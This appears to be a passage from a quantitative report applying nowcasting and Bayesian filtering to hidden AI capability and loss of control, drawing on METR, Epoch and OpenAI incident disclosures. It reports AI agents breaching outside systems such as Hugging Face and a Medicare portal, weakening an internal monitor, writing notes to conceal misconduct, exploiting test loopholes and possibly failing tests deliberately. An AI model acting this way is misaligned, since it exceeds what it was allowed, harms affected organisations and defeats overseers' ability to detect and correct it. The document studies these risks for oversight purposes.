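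An evaluator therefore needs evidence beyond the scores. OpenAI gave METR access to GPT-5.6 Sol's unedited reasoning, where an intention to fail might be visible. METR observed that the model was often aware of its situation and reasoned about the test environment. This would make deliberate failure easier but doesn't show that it happened. METR doesn't estimate how much any deliberate failure affected the time horizon.

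Reading an AI model's reasoning helps only if the model doesn't control what it reveals there. METR has tested how well AI models follow instructions about what to write in their reasoning. Across four models, the average success rate on unfamiliar tasks was 2.9 per cent, and a little extra training raised it to 8.8 per cent. That is still low, but evaluators would have to repeat the test on each new model before relying on its reasoning as a second source of evidence.

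## Present AI capability when the newest models are not public

AI companies use their newest models internally before releasing them, and some models are never released. Public test scores therefore lag behind the best existing models, much as disease reports lag behind infections. To estimate present capability, an analyst has to decide whose capability to estimate, and then model the delay between the end of a model's training and its first public score.

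### Whose capability?

The hidden state could be the capability of the best released model, of the best model in existence, or of the best model at each company. A school that wants to know how well the software its pupils use can write essays needs the first. A government worried about AI speeding up AI research needs one of the other two, because companies can do that research with models they haven't released.

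If the state is a list with one capability score per company, the capability of the best model in existence is the largest score in the list. Its expected value is higher than the largest of the individual estimates. Suppose five companies are each estimated at 160 on a capability index, with independent Gaussian errors of standard deviation 2. The expected value of the largest score is then about 162.3, because at least one company is probably above its estimate.

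The analyst also has to specify how much computing power the model uses. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a blog post about recursive self-improvement (AI systems developing their own successors), quotes Peter Wildeford's guess that AI companies run their models with something like 10,000 times as much computing power as ordinary users. He gives no evidence for the figure there, but if it's roughly right, the same model can do more inside the company than outside it.

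### A reporting triangle for models

Outsiders learn about a model in stages. The company finishes training it, lets its staff use it, and may then release it, after which independent testers can test it. In the invented example below, it is the end of October, and outsiders can't yet see the last index value.

| Model | Trained | Used internally | Released | Independently tested | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
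| A | January | February | March | April | 150 |
| B | April | May | June | July | 155 |
| C | July | August | October | – | 161 |
| D | October | October | – | – | 168 |

Independent testers would estimate the frontier at 155, and an analyst who trusts the company's own published scores would estimate it at 161. The true value is 168. The empty cells belong to the strongest models and are empty because of right truncation, as in the epidemic triangle.

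This triangle is harder to complete than an epidemic's. Each row is a single model instead of hundreds of cases, so there is little data for estimating the delays. The delays may also depend on capability, since a company may hold back a model because it's unusually strong. Outsiders also don't know how many rows there are, because they learn that an unreleased model exists only through a disclosure or a leak, whereas a health department knows to include a row for yesterday even if it has no reports from that day.

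Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has disclosed some of its unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training them in July, August–September and September–October 2026, respectively. It has no plans to release Model 2, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Late reports will therefore never fill Model 2's row in the reporting triangle, so the triangle has a reporting fraction below one as well as a delay.

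A constant delay makes the public estimate of the level too low but leaves steady growth unchanged. A lengthening delay distorts growth too. If the best existing model has capability $C(t)$ and the public sees it after a delay $L(t)$, the released frontier is $C(t - L(t))$. With true growth $g$, it grows at

$$g \left(1 - \frac{dL}{dt}\right)$$

If the delay before models are released rises steadily from three to six months over a year, the public sees nine months of progress in twelve, so growth appears 25 per cent slower than it is. If growth had really sped up by a third over that year, the public would see no change in its rate.

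### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The most detailed public evidence about these empty cells comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff had access to Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, as well as figures on computing power, headcount and AI use, and held about 15 interviews. METR took no payment, though it accepted free use of Anthropic's models for the work.

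Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models. The new scores are therefore Anthropic's own, and the last column of the triangle is still empty for these models. METR dated each model by when most Anthropic employees could first use it, so its estimates refer to the frontier inside the company. Two weeks later, Kinniment and colleagues published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* for METR, which covers public models and so estimates a different hidden state.

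The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that the scores of Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8).

Anthropic published a figure of 1.7 in the technical documentation for its model Haiku 5.5. METR's figure is 1.9, and according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR explained that it is higher because it includes newer, still unreleased models. The difference is small compared with the width of the interval, but the newer models also help distinguish a lasting acceleration from a single jump.

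Suppose the index used to grow by 15 points a year. Recent scores could be explained by a jump of 10 points followed by growth at the old rate, or by steady growth of 28.5 points a year. Both explanations predict a total gain of about 21 points nine months after the change. They predict gains of 25 and 28.5 points after twelve months, and 28.8 and 35.6 points after fifteen. Most of the evidence about which explanation is right comes from the latest models, which outsiders can't see. Brinsa reports that in METR's data, the newer unreleased models made a lasting change look more plausible.

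### How firm is the figure of 1.9?

The 95 per cent interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models for the fit or the assumption about how task difficulty is distributed. Under other assumptions, the estimate ranges from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9, and METR found that most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. Based partly on evidence it couldn't publish, METR's overall judgement is that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. The team wasn't unanimous, and METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

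When METR included models from all developers, it got a ratio of 1.4. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's two possible explanations for the difference. The figures for Anthropic's earlier models may be too low, or Anthropic may tune its models less to benchmarks than others do. The first would matter because the ratio is the current growth rate divided by the earlier one. If growth is now 28.5 points a year, an earlier rate of 15 gives 1.9, but an earlier rate of 20 gives only 1.4. A third possible reason is that the combined figure presumably omits the other companies' newest models, since METR had this kind of access only at Anthropic.

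METR lists reasons why its overall estimate could be too low. Some growth rates seem to have risen further recently, automating more research tasks could speed up progress again, and the index has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects. The estimate could also be too high, because METR may have given too little weight to causes other than AI. The index favours tasks that are easy to check, and Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. The benchmarks are also increasingly saturated.

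In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said that the most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive in October. METR considers this very weak evidence. Even if the answers were accurate, the company wouldn't progress 12 times as fast, because some work, such as waiting for training runs, can't be hurried. If AI sped up half of the work twelvefold and left the other half unchanged, the whole would go about 1.8 times as fast. The polls are therefore compatible with a doubling of the company's rate of progress, but also with many other figures.

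METR is confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to train models) did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the acceleration today, and that other causes played a larger role in late 2025. Estimating the current level of capability doesn't require this split, but forecasting does, because AI's contribution may grow as the models improve.

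### What readers cannot check

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the published assessment. METR says the company redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The removed material includes intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

In Bayesian terms, METR published its posterior but few of the observations behind it, so a reader with a different prior can't redo the update. Suppose an evaluator's posterior for the acceleration is Gaussian with mean 2.0 and standard deviation 0.4. The evidence alone must have given an estimate of about 3.4 if the evaluator's prior had mean 1.2 and standard deviation 0.5, but only 2.0 if the prior mean was already 2.0. METR's staff hadn't expected a marked acceleration, which suggests that the redacted evidence was fairly strong, but outsiders can't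 tell how strong. Readers also can't safely average METR's figure with Anthropic's 1.7, because both rely on many of the same scores.

ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports a reply by Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic. He accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argues that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR. This is a reasonable argument for withholding training methods, but it does not help a reader who needs to know whether the true figure is nearer 1.3 or 3. McCandlish also promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its pace "in the coming weeks".

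Anthropic and METR both had interests in the result. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, which could make fast progress look attractive, while its safety commitments could make it convenient to stay below a threshold. METR acknowledges that criticising redactions might limit its future access to companies. One METR team member had discussed a role at Anthropic and declined a job offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety.

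A second METR report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), shows how much of a private estimate a public statement can leave out. It compares the public and private versions of a report that Anthropic issued in August. According to Brinsa, the public version stated that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version had a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also called it plausible that the true factor exceeded 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

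If an estimate of 1.97 has a symmetric error with a standard deviation of 0.3, the probability that the true factor exceeds 2 is 46 per cent. Anthropic believed its estimate was probably too high, which would lower this probability, but not to near zero. Readers could tell from the public wording that the estimate was below 2, but not how close to 2 it was. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's verdict that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

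METR agreed with Anthropic that the models that existed on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it thinks those models may already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

### Which process model?

To extrapolate the last known score to today, an analyst needs a rule for how the frontier grows. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares eight such rules. In the table, $y$ is the capability measure and $t$ is time in years.

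| Curve | Rule |
|---|---|
| Linear | $y = a + bt$ |
| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models, another for the rest |
| Piecewise linear | One line, or two with a break that the data select |
| Log-augmented | $y = a + t(b + c \ln t)$ |
| Quadratic | $y = a + bt + ct^2$ |
| Power law | $y = a + b(t + t_0)^p$, with $p > 1$ |
| Exponential | $y = a + b e^{ct}$ |
| Hyperbolic | $y = a + b/(t_0 - t)$ |

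The linear curve assumes constant growth, while the hyperbolic one reaches infinity at the finite time $t_0$. Epoch fitted each curve to four measures: its own index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index from WeirdML, a set of unusual programming tasks.

A more flexible curve nearly always fits past data better, so Epoch tested the curves on data not used to fit them. It fitted each curve to the early observations and recorded its errors on later ones, then added one observation to the fit and repeated the test. The main score was the average error over the six months after each cut-off. These errors are like a filter's innovations, but over a longer horizon. Epoch also checked whether the best-scoring curve changed when it dropped a single observation or a block of them.

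The reasoning split did best on the first three measures. Reasoning models started at a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as the others. On WeirdML, a single straight line did best. This may be because WeirdML allows only five attempts and no outside tools, a setting developers haven't trained for. But the series has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a break might not be visible. The three accelerating measures mostly cover mathematics and programming, where computers can check the answers.

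Epoch couldn't determine the growth rate precisely, because several accelerating curves predicted about as well as the split. The split also benefits from hindsight, since Epoch already knew about reasoning models when it drew up the list. An analyst in early 2024 would have had no second line to fit. The test therefore supports using the faster line while reasoning models remain the frontier, but it offers little help in anticipating the next change of this kind.

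METR and Epoch also measured different accelerations. Epoch's break came with the first reasoning models in 2024, while METR's comparison starts in October 2025 and includes most of the early reasoning period in the slower past. If both are right, growth has sped up twice. A process model with a drifting growth rate, like the two-part Kalman filter described earlier, could follow both changes without anyone knowing their cause, though with a delay each time.

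### A nowcast with invented numbers

Suppose the best model in a company scored 160 three months ago, and nobody outside has seen a newer score. If the index grows by 15 points a year, the estimate for today is

$$160 + \tfrac{3}{12} \times 15 = 163.8$$

If growth is 1.9 times as fast, or 28.5 points a year, the estimate is 167.1. With METR's ratio for all developers, 1.4, growth is 21 points a year and the estimate is 165.3. The old score is the same in each case, so the differences come entirely from the process model.

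The error bars have to include uncertainty about growth. Let the old score have a variance of $P_0$ and the monthly growth rate a variance of $P_g$. If the two errors are independent, the variance after $m$ months without new data is

$$P_m = P_0 + m^2 P_g$$

Suppose the score has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and growth has a mean of 28.5 points a year with a standard deviation of 6. That puts growth between about 17 and 40 points a year, slightly narrower than METR's range across analysis choices would imply. Then $P_0 = 2.25$. The standard deviation of 6 points a year is half a point a month, so $P_g = 0.25$.

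| Months since the score | Estimate | Variance from the score | Variance from growth | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 160.0 | 2.25 | 0 | 157.1–162.9 |
| 1 | 162.4 | 2.25 | 0.25 | 159.3–165.5 |
| 3 | 167.1 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 163.0–171.3 |
| 6 | 174.3 | 2.25 | 9 | 167.7–180.8 |
| 12 | 188.5 | 2.25 | 36 | 176.4–200.6 |

The first month of delay hardly widens the interval. After three months, uncertainty about growth contributes as much variance as error in the score, and each further month soon adds almost a full point on either side. These intervals are still too narrow. If the growth rate itself drifts, the drift adds variance that rises roughly with the cube of the delay. The calculation also assumes that the analyst knows how old the score is, and dating it from the model's release would understate its age.

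Suppose an evaluator inside the company obtains a score for the current model, again with a standard deviation of 1.5. After three months of delay, the Kalman gain for that score is $4.5/(4.5 + 2.25)$, or 0.67, and the interval shrinks from 4.2 points on either side to 2.4. Better benchmarks for released models couldn't narrow the interval this much, because even a perfect measurement of the old score would leave the variance of 2.25 from growth, which gives an interval of 2.9 points on either side.

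### The highest danger detected

Governments and companies often care less about an AI model's average capability than about whether it can do something dangerous, such as carrying out a serious cyberattack. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) describes mathematically what a set of tests reveals about dangerous capabilities. It places dangers on a single scale of severity, $y$. The AI model's true level at time $t$ is $y_t$, and the estimate $\hat{y}$ is the highest level that any test detects. Tests never detect a danger above the true level, so $\hat{y}$ is a lower bound on $y_t$.

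The quality of the tests enters through a *test sensitivity* $r(u)$, which measures how densely the tests cover severity $u$. Divide the scale into tiny steps of width $du$. The tests detect the danger in a step below $y_t$ with probability $r(u)\,du$. The estimate can be as low as $y$ only if the tests miss every step between $y$ and $y_t$. Multiplying the probabilities of all these misses gives

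$$P(\hat{y} \le y) = \exp\left(-\int_y^{y_t} r(u)\, du\right)$$

If the sensitivity is a constant $k$, the gap between the true level and the estimate follows an exponential distribution. On a scale that starts at zero, the bias is

$$E[\hat{y}] - y_t = -\frac{1 - e^{-k y_t}}{k}$$

which is close to $-1/k$ once $y_t$ is large. With $k = 2$, the tests understate the danger by half a unit on average, and by more than one unit 14 per cent of the time. With $k = 2/3$, the average gap is 1.5 units, and a gap of more than one unit occurs about half the time.

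The same formula gives the lag in noticing that a model has crossed a danger threshold $y^*$. Only tests for dangers at or above the threshold can detect the crossing. If the sensitivity there is 2, capability rises by another half unit on average before a test detects the crossing. If the sensitivity there is only 2/3, the expected lag is 1.5 units, however thoroughly testers have covered the dangers below the threshold.

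Bova and colleagues simulated testing programmes that grow over time and concluded that testers should divide their effort between severe dangers and dangers near the current estimated frontier. Tests near the frontier keep advancing the estimate, and tests for severe dangers limit how far it lags. They also cite competition between AI companies and uncertainty about how capabilities develop as causes of poor testing.

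These lags are measured in units of capability, so faster progress makes them shorter in time but leaves the same amount of danger undetected. If testers see only released models and danger rises by $g$ a year, a release delay of $L$ years adds $gL$ to the gap, for a total of about $1/k + gL$. With $k = 2$, growth of one unit a year and a delay of six months, the two terms are equal. Doubling the growth rate would double only the second term.

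The single scale is the most doubtful assumption. An AI system may be expert at hacking and poor at biology, so a strong result in one is weak evidence about the other. Bova and colleagues offer tentative support for an ordering, because evaluators expect more severe dangers to be harder for AI systems to achieve. Such an ordering makes sense within one field, so it would be safer to give the model separate scales for cyberattacks, biological weapons and so on, each with its own sensitivity.

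The formula also assumes that there are no false positives. If 20 tests cover levels above the true one and each has a 2 per cent chance of a false pass, the chance of at least one false pass is 33 per cent. If one occurs, the highest result is an error, and the estimate is no longer a lower bound. GPT-5.6 Sol often exploited loopholes in METR's tests, which is one way a false pass can happen. Evaluators can guard against this by reading the transcript of any result that would raise the estimate.

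The lag calculation also assumes that missed dangers are ones the test suite doesn't cover, so the same tests will miss them again in the next model. If the misses were instead independent accidents, a second round of testing would double $k$ and halve the average gap. Real misses are probably a mixture, so repeating the tests may catch dangers missed by chance, but not those for which nobody has written a test. Deliberate underperformance would be worse, because the tests might become less sensitive as models became more capable, which would widen the gap.

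### Scoring a nowcast with no final count

A disease nowcast can be checked a few weeks later, when the late reports have arrived, but there is never a final count for AI capability. Model 2 may never have a public score, and even a released model has only test results, which measure its capability with error. One might conclude that a nowcast of unreleased capability is only an opinion, even when it is given with error bars.

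Some of the missing values can be filled in later. When a company releases a model, it may disclose when training finished, and independent testers can then score the model. An analyst can compare that score with an earlier nowcast for the date training finished. Epoch tested growth curves in much the same way, using only the data before each cut-off to predict what came after. METR's assessment also filled in missing values for models that Anthropic had not released.

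This check can detect overconfidence after only a few models. Suppose an analyst's 95 per cent intervals contain the later score only 70 per cent of the time. The chance of at least two misses in eight models is then 74 per cent, compared with 6 per cent for sound intervals. In practice the evidence accumulates more slowly, because one wrong growth rate would cause errors in several successive predictions, so the misses wouldn't be independent.

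Companies may also hold back their strongest models, in which case a nowcast could be accurate for every released model and still underestimate the frontier. A model may get further training or new safeguards before release, so its public score may not match its internal one. Testers also often get higher scores from an old model as their tools improve. If a model scored 166 when it was new and 169 a year later, the second score better estimates what it could do with good tools, but the first may be closer to what anyone could have done with it at the time.

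An analyst can prevent some of these disputes by publishing each nowcast with its date, the hidden state it refers to, the assumed tools and computing budget, and a full probability distribution. A company could also deposit internal scores with an outside body for later publication, perhaps after a year, when they would be less useful to competitors. This would supply data on models that are never released, although the scores would still be the company's own unless the outside body had also run the tests. An outside body can in principle get access to several companies at once. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of the risks from AI agents inside AI companies, and METR reported no important redactions beyond those noted in the text.

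## Estimating loss of control over AI systems

In 2026 AI companies disclosed incidents in which their agents (AI models that use programs and websites to carry out tasks) did things nobody had authorised. Some agents entered other organisations' computer systems, and the AI companies often found out weeks or months later. Whether an AI system is doing something similar today is a hidden state that outsiders have to infer from late and incomplete reports.

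### A state with three parts

Loss of control is a condition in which AI systems act outside what their operators authorised and the operators cannot reliably stop or correct them. An analyst could represent it with three variables:

- *Unauthorised activity*: whether any AI system is currently acting without permission.
- *Access*: whether that system can reach only the machine it was given, other systems inside the company, or systems outside it.
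- *Reversibility*: whether the operators could still stop the system and take back its access if they knew about it.

Operators lose control only if there is unauthorised activity that they can no longer reverse. An agent that breaks into a website during a test and stops when the test ends has acted without authorisation and with wide access, but its activity is still reversible. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue of 44 cases, uses a similar scale, grading each incident by how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent, from routine security up to an active effort to shut it down. According to METR, surviving a high-priority shutdown effort appears well beyond the abilities agents have shown so far.

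A filter for loss of control has to carry a separate probability for each combination of the variables, because a small numerical error can mean the wrong condition altogether. Capability moves along a smooth scale, so an estimate of it that is one point off is still nearly right. The seven combinations are no unauthorised activity and three levels of access, each either reversible or not. If several systems are acting without permission, the state can describe the one that would be hardest to stop. The calculations in the fault-and-alarm example are enough to update these probabilities.

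Some changes in this state are also irreversible. An analyst who underestimates capability in March can correct the estimate in June, usually with little harm done, but by June an unauthorised system may be impossible to stop. Suppose the operators have a 30 per cent chance each month of detecting such a system, and can stop it if they do. Each month they miss it, there is a 5 per cent chance that it becomes impossible to stop. They will then detect it in time in about 90 per cent of cases. If the monthly chance of detection is 2 per cent, they will detect it in time in only 29 per cent.

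### What the observation model has to supply

Let $N_t$ be the number of hours that agents worked in month $t$, and $r_t$ the number of unauthorised incidents per hour. Let $q_t$ be the probability that anyone ever detects an incident, and $s_t$ the share of detected incidents that the company eventually discloses. The expected number of incidents from month $t$ that are public by date $T$ is

$$E[n_t] = N_t\, r_t\, q_t\, s_t\, F(T-t)$$

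where $F(T-t)$ is the probability that an incident destined to become public has done so by then. It combines the delay from event to discovery with the delay from discovery to disclosure. False alarms add to the count.

Just as reported cases are the product of infections and the reporting fraction, disclosed incidents are the product of several factors, including how prone the agents are to misconduct, how many hours they work and what fraction of incidents is detected. If a company discloses 4 incidents from one quarter and 12 from the next, its agents may have become three times as prone to misconduct. But if they worked twice as many hours and the fraction of incidents detected rose by half, their conduct hasn't changed.

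OpenAI began searching its old records after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that the search covers about 50 petabytes of data and costs more than $500,000 a day. The search goes back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026), so it does not cover earlier incidents. These figures describe the size of the search, but to calculate an incident rate, an analyst would need the number of agent-hours in each month and the share of them that OpenAI has already searched.

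The **probability of detection** depends on the monitors' coverage as well as their quality. A monitor that detects 90 per cent of incidents in the activity it covers, but covers only a fifth of all activity, detects 18 per cent overall. Coverage mattered in the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) concludes that the guardrails OpenAI uses for its public products would have detected the incident as unsafe. Forlini's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) reports that OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to all evaluation runs and all training by trial and error. If OpenAI finds more incidents from late 2026 than from early 2026, the wider coverage could be the reason.

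OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* warns in its technical documentation that the company's monitor can miss problems and flag legitimate activity. When misconduct is rare, even a low false-alarm rate can make most flags false. Suppose 1 session in 100,000 involves unauthorised activity, and a monitor flags 90 per cent of those sessions and 0.1 per cent of ordinary ones. In a million sessions it will flag 9 real cases and about 1,000 harmless ones, so less than 1 per cent of its flags are real. A company that can't review every flag may make the monitor less sensitive, which lowers the probability of detection.

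All of these quantities may depend on how capable the system is. In METR's 2025 experiments, leading models struggled to evade monitors, although small models could learn to evade larger monitors. Hidden activity was easier to detect when it was harder for the model to carry out. Any given task is easier for a more capable model, so if this pattern holds, detection becomes less likely as capability rises. The activity itself can also reduce detection. Ghaffary (2026), in *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior*, reports that OpenAI found cases where its agents' actions had weakened an internal monitoring system.

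One of the few published rates concerns notes that some models wrote during training, telling themselves to conceal mistakes or misconduct. OpenAI detected this in 2.15 per cent of the monitored summaries for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.27 per cent for its successor, GPT-6 Astra, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI*. If detection was equally good for both models, the behaviour became eight times rarer. But the figures would be the same if the behaviour had only halved and the monitor had caught a quarter as large a share of it. The monitor may well have been just as good for the newer model, but the two percentages can't show whether it was.

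### The incidents of 2026

The table gives the dates of five OpenAI incidents. "Discovery" is the date on which OpenAI itself recognised what had happened.

| Incident | Event | Discovery | Outsiders told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of an exposed access key | 15 May | 25 May | 16 September |
| Medicare statistics portal | 18 June | By 12 August | 10 September |
| Payment from a cryptocurrency wallet | 26 June | September | By 16 October |
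| Hugging Face intrusion | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July |
| Unrelated instructions in work summaries | 18 July | 9 August | 16 September |

The delay from event to discovery ranges from about 9 days to more than two months, and the delay from discovery to disclosure from less than a day to 114 days. OpenAI discovered the misuse of the access key after 10 days but didn't disclose it until almost four months later.

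The Medicare case has the most detailed record. An OpenAI agent gained access to non-public files on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. By the dates usually given, OpenAI notified the Australian government 84 days later (83 in Australian time, since the event date is American and the notification date Australian). Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the steps from government emails. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident within 54 days, and took at least another 29 to notify the agency that runs the portal. Agency staff read the email almost 36 hours after it arrived, and took the portal offline on 15 September, 88 days after the event.

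OpenAI attributed the delay between discovery and notification to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later told the Australian parliament that it would have been better to give partial information early. A filter could use an early, partial report if it came with a suitably large error variance, but it can't use a finding that the company withholds while checking it.

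Hugging Face noticed the attack on its systems before OpenAI did. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had stopped an attack by an autonomous agent, without knowing whose it was. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, when it contacted Hugging Face about access credentials that had turned up in a separate investigation. Detecting an attack and identifying the system behind it are therefore separate observations, each with its own delay. An operator can't switch off its agent in response to an attack until it knows that the agent is responsible.

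Other companies' incidents have fewer public dates. Anadolu Agency reported in July that Anthropic had disclosed that its models breached three organisations during evaluations going back to April, so the oldest case was about three months old or more. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* reports that Meta and Moonshot AI also disclosed incidents months after they happened. A Gemini model from Google reportedly gained access to three companies' systems during a cybersecurity test in May 2026. *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, on the Ukrainian news site bzh.life, gives that month but no date of discovery, so the case can't be used to estimate a delay.

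### How many incidents become public

Companies partly decide what share of their incidents to disclose. Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's agents had taken over a dormant German wiki in the spring, and that OpenAI officials knew but chose not to disclose it. OpenAI said it made this choice because the activity was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported.

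On 16 September, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* introduced a regular process for such disclosures. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* gives targets of six business days for cases that are ready to publish and 12 for those that need a minor investigation. Complex cases, including those in which the company may have to notify an outside organisation, have no fixed deadline, so the targets don't cover some of the most serious incidents. The process is voluntary, and OpenAI cautions that its reports are neither complete nor a measure of how often misconduct occurs.

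By mid-October OpenAI's public list contained 19 incidents. OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of misaligned agent activity by 26 September, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). The ratio of these numbers isn't a disclosure rate, because one incident can affect many organisations and some affect nobody outside the company.

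METR's catalogue has a similar problem. Of its 44 incidents, 21 come from Anthropic's published model documentation and 3 from an OpenAI blog post. Anthropic's models may misbehave more often, or Anthropic may have described more cases in enough detail for METR to include them. Another 18 come from METR's own evaluations, where staff picked the most interesting of more than 100 cases of cheating. Companies shared the remaining two anonymously.

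With two independent sources of reports, an analyst can estimate how many incidents both have missed. Ecologists use this method, *capture–recapture*, to count animals. Suppose a company's search finds 30 incidents, outsiders separately report 10, and 5 are on both lists. The company found half of the outsiders' incidents. If it also found half of all incidents, there were 60 in total. The two lists contain 35 different incidents, so both sources would have missed 25.

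Conspicuous incidents are probably more likely to appear on both lists, which would make the estimate too low. The outsiders' list also has to be independent of the company's. Kwon agreed that Australia might never have discovered the Medicare breach without OpenAI's email, so that case belongs only on the company's list. If a company published the date and discoverer of every incident, outsiders could attempt the calculation.

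### Why the known delays are too short

Disclosed incidents are a right-truncated sample, like the reports in an epidemic's reporting triangle, so the longest delays are missing.

Suppose incidents occur at a steady rate for six months, and the delay before discovery is exponentially distributed with a mean of six months. At the end of the period, the company has found only 37 per cent of the incidents. The average delay for those incidents is 1.7 months, less than a third of the true average. An analyst who took 1.7 months as typical would conclude that the company had found nearly everything from the early months and would underestimate the total.

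The nowcasting correction for right truncation also applies here, but only to incidents that someone eventually discovers. Incidents that leave no trace in the records have no delay to estimate, and the data alone can't show how many there are.

Selection can also bias the published delays upward. Monitors catch some incidents quickly. AI News' *OpenAI uses GPT-5.4 to monitor AI agents, revealing misalignment risks* describes a system that rates each monitored session within 30 minutes of its end. If a company seldom publishes the incidents it catches this way, the public ones will come mostly from searches of old records and will have unusually long delays. The published delays will then be too long for monitored activity as a whole, but they will still omit the incidents that nobody has found.

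### What silence means

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that an unauthorised system is active in a company. Six months pass and nobody reports one. If the prior probability is $\pi$ and the monthly probability of detection is $q$, the probability after $n$ silent months is

$$\frac{\pi(1-q)^n}{\pi(1-q)^n + 1 - \pi}$$

If $q$ is 30 per cent, an active system would go undetected for six months only 12 per cent of the time, so six months without a detection lowers the probability that a system is active from 5 per cent to about 0.6 per cent. If $q$ is 2 per cent, an active system would go undetected 89 per cent of the time, and the probability is still about 4.5 per cent. The two analysts have the same observations, and their estimates differ only because of what they know about detection.

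This formula assumes that no new unauthorised activity begins in the meantime. If such activity has a 0.5 per cent chance of beginning each month, each monthly estimate needs a predict step as well as an update.

| Monthly detection | After six silent months, no new activity | After six silent months, new activity possible | Long-run level under silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.6% | 1.7% | 1.2% |
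| 2% | 4.5% | 7.1% | 25% |

With weak detection, the estimated probability rises from its starting value of 5 per cent even though nothing has been detected, because new activity can begin faster than the lack of detections rules it out. After several years, the estimate approaches 25 per cent.

A lack of public reports is weaker evidence against loss of control than a lack of reports inside the company. If discoveries take three months to become public, six months without a public report reflect only three months of monitoring. With a 30 per cent chance of detection each month and no new activity, the probability of loss of control falls to 1.8 per cent, compared with 0.6 per cent if there were no reporting delay.

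The same reasoning applies when a company says it has found no incidents. Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the Australian inquiry that the company wasn't aware of any cases involving Australian government websites. This is reassuring to the extent that a search would have found any such cases. OpenAI could honestly have said in July that it knew of no breach at Medicare, because it didn't discover the June incident until August.

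Even the content of known incidents depends on what people could detect. METR says none of the 44 agents in its catalogue took effective steps to disable monitors or erase the evidence in its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught them all. But an agent that had erased the evidence would have been much less likely to enter the catalogue, and METR says it can't rule out far more severe incidents that companies missed or didn't report.

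### Planned measurement

Incident reports depend on what someone happens to notice. In a planned test, the evaluator decides how many runs to observe and examines every one, so the number of runs without misconduct is also known. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 runs. These occurred in 10 runs, or 8.2 per cent of the total. If the runs were independent, the 95 per cent interval for that share is roughly 4 to 15 per cent. The 19 actions are not independent evidence, because runs with one unsanctioned action often had more.

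The rate of misconduct in the test runs doesn't apply to ordinary use, which involves different tasks, tools and safeguards. Suppose 1 per cent of ordinary sessions resembled the test runs and had the same rate of misconduct, while the rate in the rest was 0.01 per cent. The overall rate would be about 0.09 per cent, some ninety times lower than in the test, but a million sessions a day would still produce over 900 cases daily. To apply a test result to ordinary use, an evaluator has to know how often the test conditions occur there.

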